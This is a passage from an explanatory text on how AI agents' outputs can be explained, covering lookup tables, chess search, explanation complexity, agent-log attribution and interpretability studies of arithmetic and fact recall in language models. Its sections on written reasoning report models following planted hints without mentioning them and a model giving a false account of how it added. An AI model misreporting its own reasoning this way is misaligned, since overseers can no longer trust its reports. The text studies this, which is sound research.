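|---|---|---|
| Actors | An actor imagined the conversation and wrote a reply | The actor's |
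| Program | The model worked out the reply in advance | The designer's general aim, and perhaps the model's own reason |
| Chance | A random process produced those characters | Nobody's |

The actor might explain that Aunt Bertha has guessed the judge was testing her and is pleased to have caught him. The director of the project may not know this, just as the people who ran MYCIN did not always know why a rule was there. Some writers might not know either. Block allows that the programmers could use a psychological theory about Aunt Bertha to decide what she would say. A writer who did this could include a joke because the theory predicted it, without finding it funny.

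The designer who used the transformation can justify every row in the same way, by saying that it contains what the model would have said. This is accurate but no more informative than being told that a chess move leads to the quickest mate. To find out why the model made this joke, she has to go back to the original program. She can run it again with the same random numbers and the same two messages, without examining the other 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ replies. What she learns depends on how the model works. McDermott allows for a model that stores its beliefs either as readable statements or in the weights of a neural network. If they are in the weights, a complete record of the calculation might not show her the reason.

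If she has lost the model, she can't recover it from the table, since many different programs would produce the same rows. The builders of XPLAIN were better off because their system saved the reasons for each step as it wrote the code.

The table that came about by chance has no designer to ask about its replies. A reader can still explain that the joke is a good reply because the judge tried a trick and Aunt Bertha noticed, but this played no part in getting the joke into the table. If actors had written the table, one good joke would be some evidence that they were trying to sound like Aunt Bertha in other rows too. A reader who knows only that chance filled the table should expect gibberish next, however good the joke was.

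Someone could read part of this table and decide to use it because the replies were sensible. She would then have a reason for keeping the rows she had read, though no actor or model had a reason for writing them. But she could read only a few billion rows in a lifetime, even at one per second.

If the copies got mixed up, nobody could tell them apart by testing the tables themselves. The director of the actors might pick up the chance copy by mistake and explain that a member of her team wrote the joke because Aunt Bertha would enjoy catching the judge. Her explanation would be true of her own table but false of the one in her hands.

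## Agents whose outputs come from many internal steps

Anyone with a copy of the conversation table can trace each reply to one row. This doesn't work for a program that computes its answer through a chain of intermediate results, because no single stored item accounts for the output. An explanation has to cover the whole chain or be a shorter description that accounts for the output equally well.

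### A chess program that searches ahead

A simple chess program chooses its move in four steps:

1. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on for a fixed number of turns.
2. It scores each final position with a formula, such as one point for each of its own pawns and nine for its queen, minus the same for the opponent's pieces.
3. Working backward, it gives each earlier position the highest score that can follow if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.
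4. It plays the move with the highest score.

None of these steps is hard to follow. Suppose the program has two possible moves, looks only as far as the reply, and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Retreat | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The program retreats. If the −2 had been +2, capturing would have scored +1 and the program would have captured, even though nothing about retreating had changed. A lookup table's output depends only on the entry for the current input, but this program retreats because of what would have followed a capture.

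A real chess position has about 35 legal moves, which is the number the textbook uses in its estimate of 35¹⁰⁰ table entries. A program that looks four turns ahead, two for each side, generates 35 + 35² + 35³ + 35⁴ = 1,544,760 positions. The program is far from simulatable, because someone reading one position per second would need about 54 eight-hour days to read the trace of a single move.

The designer can prove that the move is best without reading most of these positions. To show that the move guarantees its score, she needs only one good follow-up to each of the opponent's 35 replies, and then the 35 replies to each follow-up, which makes 1,225 final positions. To show that no other move guarantees more, she needs one good reply by the opponent to each move the program could make, which makes another 1,225. The two sets share one position, so the total is 2,449, or about 40 minutes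 of reading. But if the program looks eight turns ahead, even the shortest proof covers about three million positions.

The designer can always explain the method and the scoring formula. Often she can also give a short reason for the move, such as that every alternative loses the queen. But if the best two moves score 0.31 and 0.29 on a more detailed formula, the comparison itself may be the shortest explanation.

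### Twenty switches in one step or nineteen

More steps do not always make an output harder to explain. The agent that reports whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs 1,048,576 rows if it uses one table, but a designer can also build it from smaller parts:

| Design | Lookups per answer | Rows in total |
|---|---|---|
| One table | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Four small tables | 4 | 224 |
| 19 two-input gates | 19 | 76 |

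In the four-table design, three tables each take six switches as input and output whether an odd number of them are on. The fourth takes these three outputs and the last two switches. The largest tables have six inputs, and so 64 rows.

The gates are all XOR gates, which output 1 if exactly one of their two inputs is 1. The first gate combines switches 1 and 2, the next combines that result with switch 3, and so on. Each gate is itself a table of four rows. After every gate, the result is 1 if an odd number of the switches combined so far are on. That one sentence explains the whole device for every input, and would still do so if the device had 1,000 switches.

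The large table gives the same answers, but the rule is harder to see. Each row contains only "odd" or "even", and changing any switch leads to a row with the opposite answer, so nearby rows seem to have little in common. Mistakes are also harder to find. A wrong row in the large table affects only one combination of switches and could go unnoticed for years, whereas a wrong row in the first gate affects a quarter of all combinations, so a few tests would probably reveal it.

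Arithmetic involves the same choice between storing answers and computing them. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, note that tables save computation but use more memory, while circuits for operations like addition need little storage and work for numbers of any length. A table of sums for every pair of four-digit numbers has 100 million rows. Adding column by column needs only 200 rows, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and a person who understands carrying can explain any sum.

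A short general statement can replace the steps in the switch circuit, but not those in the chess program. The chess program's intermediate results also have a clear meaning, since each is the best score the program can guarantee from a particular position. But there are over a million of these results, and knowing what they mean doesn't tell anyone which will be highest. A chain of 19 randomly chosen gates would have as many steps as the switch circuit, but probably no simple description.

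### The cost of finding a reason

A person can also skip the steps and ask which parts of the input mattered. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation such questions take to answer. Its example is a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as improving the motivation and deleting two formulas. The author might instead ask for a smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else is true of it. Having more than ten pages in a font below 11 points might be such a reason.

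Let f be a model with n yes-or-no inputs, and let x be the values it received. The smallest change is the fewest values in x that someone must flip to change the output. A sufficient reason is a set S of inputs such that f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S.

With a full table, a computer can answer both questions by brute force. For the 20 switches, it can find the smallest change by searching the million rows for the one most similar to x that has a different output. To find a smallest sufficient reason, it can try every set of switches and check all the rows that agree with x on that set. This takes at most 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) checks, which is less than the square of the number of rows. The work is modest only in comparison with such a large table. With 60 inputs, the table would have more than 10¹⁸ rows, while a decision tree or neural network on the same inputs could still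 be small.

Both questions are easy to answer for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts cleaning if its score is at least zero. The score starts at −5. Visible dirt adds 4, the owner being out adds 3, a full battery adds 2, and night subtracts 5. If there is visible dirt in the afternoon, the owner is out and the battery is full, the score is 4, so the robot cleans.

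We can rank the inputs by how much each would lower the score if it changed: nightfall by 5, removing the dirt by 4, the owner's return by 3 and a low battery by 2. Nightfall alone would stop the robot, so it is the smallest change that alters the decision. To find a sufficient reason, we fix the most important facts first and assume the worst about the rest. Daytime and dirt leave a score of −1, which isn't enough. Adding that the owner is out raises it to 2, so these three facts guarantee cleaning whatever the battery level. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses a similar ranking for some models that transform each input separately and then add the results.

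In a decision tree, the branch that an input follows is a sufficient reason for the output, because the test results along it determine that output. It may not be the smallest such reason. If the tree tests A before B but the output depends only on B, the test of A is unnecessary. Finding the smallest reason can require searching through a very large number of combinations.

Neural networks with several layers are harder still. Barceló and colleagues show that they can imitate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, so finding an input that changes the output can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. These are their results:

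| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that give a yes once some are fixed | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

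"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, computer scientists know of no polynomial method and doubt that one exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still. The results for trees also cover binary decision diagrams like those for ACAS Xu, provided no path repeats a question.

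The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models, because the order depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. They treated the number of permitted changes as small and limited the precision of the weights. If an unproved assumption about complexity classes holds, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result comes close to proving that more steps make outputs harder to explain, but it applies to the hardest cases in each class, not to every deep network.

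### Combining simple models and explaining whole ones

Adding just one model can make an agent much harder to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by voting. The questions they studied are already intractable with only two linear models. An example suggests why. One linear model can test whether a selection of numbers adds up to at least 100, and another whether it adds up to at most 100. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 100, and there is no known quick way to find such a selection in every long list of large numbers.

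How hard an ensemble is to explain depends on the type of model in it as well as the number. A few decision trees together remain tractable for several types of explanation, even if each tree is large. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can go through one by one. Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are many of them, since ensembles of very small models are still intractable in general.

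Explaining the whole model can be easier than explaining one output. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values always determine the output. For the textbook's vacuum cleaner, that set is the latest percept. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a model has only one minimal global reason, which contains exactly the inputs that can affect the output. A single output can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. A computer can therefore find the smallest global reason for a decision tree in polynomial time, while finding the smallest reason for one output is NP-complete. The global task is also easier for neural networks, but harder for linear models.

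A global sufficient reason only lists the inputs that matter and doesn't describe how they determine the output. The result for trees and networks is therefore consistent with the one for large tables, where single outputs are easy to explain and the whole is difficult. The list may also exclude few inputs. For the 20 switches, it contains all of them, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that such lists often include nearly every input. The paper relaxes the definition so that a reason only has to hold with a certain probability, measured on a fixed set of examples. A computer can then find, in polynomial time, a global reason from which no input can be dropped, even for a neural network. The same task for a single output remains NP-hard.

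All these results describe the worst case. The small network for the 20 switches belongs to a class in which finding reasons is hard, but anyone who knows the rule can see at once that flipping any one switch changes the output and that only all 20 settings together guarantee it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which most writers connect with human understanding.

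A sufficient reason also depends only on the agent function. A table, a tree and a network that compute the same function have the same smallest reasons, and differ only in how much work it takes to find them. A sufficient reason therefore doesn't show the steps the program took. It also doesn't justify the output, since the rejected author learns that length and font size were enough to decide the rejection, but not why the journal wants short papers in large type.

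### AI agents that act over many turns

The models in these proofs produce one output from one input. Many current AI agents act over dozens or hundreds of turns. They use a large language model, a neural network that generates text, to decide when to search the web, edit a file or run another program, and each result becomes part of the input for the next decision. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes each action as depending on the entire history of observations and earlier actions, including reasoning the model has written. This history resembles a percept sequence, but it also contains the agent's own actions, and the agent has no stored table row that gives its next action.

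A log of the run records what happened at each turn, but not which earlier events mattered. Which ones mattered can also depend on the question being asked about the action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. If an auditor asks why the agent was allowed to cancel, the answer leads back to a rule about the number of passengers and the customer's confirmation. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's original request. A row in a lookup table would not separate these sources either, because it pairs a whole history with a whole action.

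Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 such questions, each with one step marked as the source of the answer. They use small language models to estimate how much each part of the history affects the choice between the actual action and an alternative without the detail in question. If three of these models agree on the source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their leading candidates. The complete system found the right step for 64.5 percent of test questions, compared with 60.4 percent for the best large commercial model they tried. Even a correct answer explains only the visible record, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from finding the causes inside the model that chose the action.

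Finding where a run went wrong is also difficult, even with a complete log, because one early decision can cause a failure many steps later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing such runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. The best configuration of *FALAT* (2026), an automatic method, identified the exact step in 46.0 percent of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1 percent of hand-crafted ones. When several agents worked together, it identified the responsible agent more often, at 68.0 and 73.0 percent respectively.

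In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures by type. They used a language model to mark problems in the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of a booking's state. Lost state appeared in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agents could recover from it. The team then used these marks to predict success and calculated how much each type of problem contributed to the prediction. This showed which problems tended to accompany failure across all runs, but not what caused any particular run to fail.

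These numbers may be unreliable. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. For a second set of tasks, it reports 17.39 percent accuracy but only 2 successes in 33 attempts, which is about 6 percent. The judge was a language model, so its marks could also be wrong.

### Spreadsheet users who saw the steps but not the reasons

Showing people each step as it happens helps, but it can leave out the agent's reasons for taking it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first gave eight people an Excel agent to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. The agent paused after each step, described what it had done and highlighted the affected cells. Participants liked following the work, but one pointed out that the agent did not explain why it had picked one option over others. Three wanted to ask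 follow-up questions, and four said the calculations were hidden behind the values in the cells.

These complaints resemble those of the medical staff who tried the digitalis program in 1979. The participants had a trace but also wanted a justification. The agent had chosen between reasonable alternatives, but the description of the chosen step did not mention them.

Sabouri and colleagues then built an agent, PISTA, that shows the formula and data behind each step, gives a reason, and lets the user ask questions or try a different approach. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent, then explained what each had done and why. The researchers counted the relevant points in these explanations, such as naming a formula or describing how a change worked. Participants made an average of 4.38 points about PISTA and 2.94 about the ordinary agent. They completed about the same share of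 the work with each, 53 percent with PISTA and 50 percent with the ordinary agent, so understanding the agent better did not clearly lead to better spreadsheets.

The study did not test whether PISTA's stated reasons actually caused its choices. A language model wrote them, and it could give a plausible reason for a formula even if that reason had not affected the choice. One participant trusted PISTA enough to feel less need to check its work thoroughly. That is sensible if the displayed formulas are correct, which a user can verify directly, but a convincing reason is weaker evidence than checking the formulas.

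### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text looks like a trace of how the model reached its answer, and it is part of the process, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it generates later ones. But each word also results from a large calculation inside the network that the text does not describe. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) points out that the text may omit or distort information that influenced the answer.

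One way to test whether a written step matters is to compare what happens with and without it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If it does so in 50 percent of runs without a step and 90 percent with it, that step has made the answer much more likely.

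In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first left the chance of the original answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error in those coordinates and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare. When other language models tried to identify them from the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped considerably with reasoning that led to wrong answers, but much less with reasoning that led to right ones.

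The experiments also suggest that some reasoning does not build toward its conclusion. When the smallest model gave a wrong answer with its extended "thinking" mode off, the step that most often changed the odds was the one that stated the answer. Du and colleagues think the model often invented that answer at the end. With thinking on, the model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onward in 61 percent of responses, up from 24 percent. This shows that no particular step was essential, but not that the model could have answered without reasoning, because the 50 completions contain reasoning too. The team tested only small models on mathematics problems, so larger models or other tasks could give different results.

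Du and colleagues review experiments that tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. Researchers added a hint to a question, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This is good evidence that the text can leave out a cause, though it doesn't show how often this happens without a planted hint. Other work in the review found that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to solve the problem.

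*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers shortened the reasoning, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. The review concludes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A designer who has checked a model's reasoning on arithmetic therefore can't assume that it will be as faithful when the model books flights.

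For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing the written reasoning with the log of actions and pointing out where they differ. If an agent writes that it will check the refund policy and then cancels a booking without opening the policy, the log shows the mismatch. If the agent does open the policy before cancelling, the log shows that it did what it said it would, but not whether the policy affected its decision.

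## Lookup tables inside neural networks

A language model's written reasoning omits most of its calculation. Anyone with a copy of the network can examine that calculation directly, and researchers doing this have found parts that behave much like entries in a lookup table. Nobody wrote these entries. A review on Neuronpedia, a website for research on the insides of AI models, compares such models to living organisms, whose mechanisms emerge without anyone intentionally programming them.

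### How researchers find a mechanism

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and its feed-forward layers process the information at each position. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs. If the total is high enough, the neuron becomes active and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

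Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that match something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some teams train a second model to imitate the feed-forward layers using features that are easier to name. A circuit is a set of neurons, features or larger parts that together produce a behavior. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch a feature off, or replace its value with the one it has on a different input, and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is right.

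### Six and nine in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. When the model calculates 36 + 59, two groups of features work in parallel:

- One group deals with the last digit. It includes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.
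- The other group estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and favors answers around 92.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The team calls the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, and says the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people do. To see what a feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which in effect gave them a table for one small part of the network.

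Features like this are useful because a single neuron that adds up separate contributions from the two last digits can't respond only when the digits sum to 5. Its total input would have to be positive for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Together, those two totals contain the contributions of a 1 and a 2 in first place, and of a 4 and a 3 in second place. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so they can't both be negative, and the neuron would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A layer of features for particular combinations avoids this, because later features can collect all the combinations that lead to the same digit.

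Interventions mostly supported the proposed circuit. When the researchers suppressed the features that detect the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit of the correct answer, 95. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would have given. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

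An entry in a table-driven agent applies to one history, whereas the model uses its feature for 6 and 9 in many kinds of text. In one example, the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The lookup accounts for the final 5, but a full explanation of the output would also have to cover how the model came to treat a citation as an addition problem, which the team leaves to future work.

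### The model's own account of its addition

The team also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This school method gives the right answer, but the features active during the calculation were the same as before, computing a rough estimate and the last digit in parallel. The reply is a reasonable justification of the answer but an incorrect account of how the model produced it, much like Aunt Bertha's remark that she was never any good at long division.

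Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it learns to add through a separate process that adjusts its weights until the answers are right. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. The example is a single exchange with one model, so it shows that a model's explanation can be wrong but not how often.

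### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method or from memory. They tested four freely available models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

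A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and later feed-forward layers produce the answer. When the team replaced the activity of every other part with its average over many problems, the remaining circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favored the correct answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep performance high.

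Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the answer has a particular remainder. Each rule has only a small effect, but together they can single out one answer. Suppose one neuron boosts 150 to 180, a second boosts 140 to 165, and a third boosts numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets a boost from all three.

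The team matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points out of 95, and had less effect on other problems. Other rules still favored the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a given problem did far more damage than removing the same number from rules that did not apply.

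This makes mistakes harder to explain than in a lookup table, where a wrong output comes from a wrong row. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, though the researchers had suspected that too few did. Those rules added slightly less support to the correct answer. The explanation for a wrong sum may therefore be a long list of neurons that each contributed slightly too little.

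The researchers defined the rule types themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the model's own categories might be different. All the models they studied read a number like 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from nearly the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles. The circles work like clock faces that start again after 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each circle. These are the angles for 36 + 59, with full turns removed:

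| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle of 100 would be enough on its own if the network could read angles exactly. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle of 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so a network that combines the two can read the circle of 100 roughly and still get the last digit right.

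The paper tested this by giving a model a problem with the wrong first number and then inserting the representation of the right one. It compared the network's actual activity for that number with a version rebuilt from only the line and circles. In GPT-J, the rebuilt version produced up to 86 percent of the real activity's increase in the correct answer's score. A curve with the same number of terms but no circles produced 37 percent. The circles worked less well on some other tasks, including dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, so they probably don't fully explain how the models represent numbers.

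In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn these into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how layers 14 to 18 get from two sets of circles to one, which is an important gap because the model does the adding in this step. They suspect the layers use a trigonometric identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but couldn't isolate this calculation in the model.

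### Where the accounts conflict

In all three accounts, the model handles the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately. The accounts differ on whether one procedure connects these parts. If the dial account is right, one explanation covers every sum, as it does for the chain of gates that computes whether an odd number of switches are on. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, explaining a sum means listing the rules that applied to it, and the list changes from sum to sum.

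Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules, but one can also describe its input as a wave that repeats every ten numbers, which is how Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves, but as one part of a larger mechanism. Anthropic's researchers also found features for answers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which don't fit the wave description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles for the sum matter less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they allow that a model may use several methods together. Both descriptions may therefore be partly right. The evidence for a single procedure is weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the best at addition, with 98 percent of the test problems right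 against 80.5 percent for GPT-J.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked Anthropic's findings in the neurons of another version of Llama 3.1 8B, without training a second model to supply the features. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the answers to 10,000 addition problems. For each of the ten last digits, they found at least one neuron whose contribution was a good guide to whether the answer ended in that digit. If one compares a problem whose answer ends in 1 with a problem whose answer doesn't, the best neuron for that digit contributes more to the first in 99.9 percent of cases.

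The team also looked for neurons that respond to remainders after division by other numbers. It found none for 3 or 7, and one each for 2 and 5. This makes it less likely that the last-digit neurons turned up by chance because the team searched so many. The result also fits the dial account, which has circles for 2, 5 and 10, though a set of separate rules for decimal numbers might include the same divisors. The features the team set out to replicate all concern the sum, and none concerns a pair of digits such as 6 and 9. The study therefore supports the end of Anthropic's last-digit path but gives no evidence for the lookup in the middle.

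A plausible label for a neuron can mislead. One of the last-digit neurons is a very good indicator that an answer ends in 7. An automatic system had described it as a neuron for years such as 2017 or 1797 in passages about US presidents and historical timelines, based on the texts in which it was most active. A person who relied on that description would not expect the neuron to matter for addition.

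### Stored facts

The idea that feed-forward layers work like tables is older than these studies of arithmetic. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed it in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), where they described a neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as a value. Nikankin and colleagues, who built on this work, say its main finding is that keys respond to particular topics or short sequences of words, and values make suitable next tokens more likely.

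A table-driven agent finds the one row that matches its input exactly. In a feed-forward layer, many keys match to some degree, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by how strongly its key matched:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is a neuron's value, and each a is that neuron's activity. If only one neuron were active, its value would be the whole output, as in a lookup table. With thousands active, no single entry accounts for what the layer does.

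In December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an attempt to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron. They studied how a model retrieves the sport that a famous athlete plays. They narrowed down where in the network this happens, but could not fully explain how the neurons there do it.

Later researchers have had more success explaining how models combine facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favor Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not go through Texas, so the two-step path is only part of the explanation.

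Arora and colleagues found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They selected 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. One neuron contributed heavily to the step from a state to its capital. Changing its activity made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions.

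In both studies, the link from Dallas to Texas is a connection between two groups of features or neurons. The circuit shows the model using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but it doesn't derive that fact from anything else.

### Why a fact may have no mechanism beyond storage

Some facts may not be derivable from anything else. Suppose 1,000 athletes have made-up names, and someone assigns each of them one of four sports at random, so that knowing 999 of the answers doesn't help with the last. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, so specifying one takes 2,000 bits. A few assignments have short descriptions, such as that everyone plays tennis, but almost all need a description about as long as the list itself. Any network that answers correctly for every name has to contain that information in some form.

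Unlike the random list of names and sports, addition follows a pattern, so a researcher who studies how a network adds can hope to find a procedure. A network that has learned the list may also have a process for recognizing each name and retrieving its sport, and researchers can study that process. But no intermediate result could explain why one name goes with tennis and another with golf, because the sports were assigned at random.

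Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. An athlete's name may suggest a nationality, and some sports are more popular in some countries. A model could learn such tendencies and store only the exceptions. Storage would then explain only part of its answer.

When a fact is arbitrary, such as which sport an athlete plays, the best explanation for why a model learned it is that the training text paired the athlete's name with the sport. Similarly, explaining the number of red beads in a MENACE matchbox requires a log of the games it played. But an entry is harder to find in a language model. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a neuron may help store many unrelated facts. Changing its weights to correct one fact may therefore change others, whereas a designer can rewrite one row of a lookup table without affecting the rest.

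### A lookup table built into the model

Some designers have given language models an actual lookup table. In Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into addresses in a large table of vectors (lists of numbers). The model retrieves the vectors at those addresses and adds them to its calculation. The table is meant to save the network from using several layers to reconstruct common names and phrases.

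This makes one step much easier to trace. Anyone who knows the formula can work out which rows a phrase will retrieve without running the rest of the network. A researcher can also blank out a row and see what changes, which is simpler than first finding where the network stores something.

Lookup doesn't necessarily make the network's outputs much easier to explain. Training fills the table, so its rows contain numbers with no obvious meaning. Different phrases can share an address. The network also adjusts the strength of each retrieved vector to suit the context, and later layers process the result along with everything else. The first three premises about lookup therefore hold for retrieving the vector but not for the word the model produces, and the fourth fails because no designer wrote the rows.

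### How much of a model these findings cover

The 96 percent figure for arithmetic covers only short problems that the model already answers correctly. The circuit can reproduce most of the model's performance on them by itself, but this doesn't show that anyone understands how. The circuit includes whole feed-forward layers, and even after the team reduced the later ones to 200 neurons each, 3,200 neurons remained for each operation.

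For more varied text, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their features only approximate the original network, and the method takes attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Arora and colleagues avoid these approximation errors by working with the network's own neurons. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behavior almost completely on a simple grammar task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. But they say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

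One response is to have AI agents do the interpreting. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a test from 84 small networks whose 163 components have known functions. Another group had trained these networks to carry out short programs, such as counting or sorting, so the team could check each explanation against the program. An agent receives a circuit and some examples, proposes what each component does, and runs experiments to test its proposals.

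The best agent chose the right one of five general roles for 79 percent of components, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common role. In 83 percent of cases, another agent correctly described what the whole network does. Agents did worse at describing in words what a component contributes, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with a reasonable hypothesis, and more often went wrong when designing the experiment or running the code to test it.

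These circuits contain about two components on average, and the agents did not have to find them, so the scores don't show how much of a large model such agents could explain. The team also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit from Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agents may have recalled some of the answers from training.

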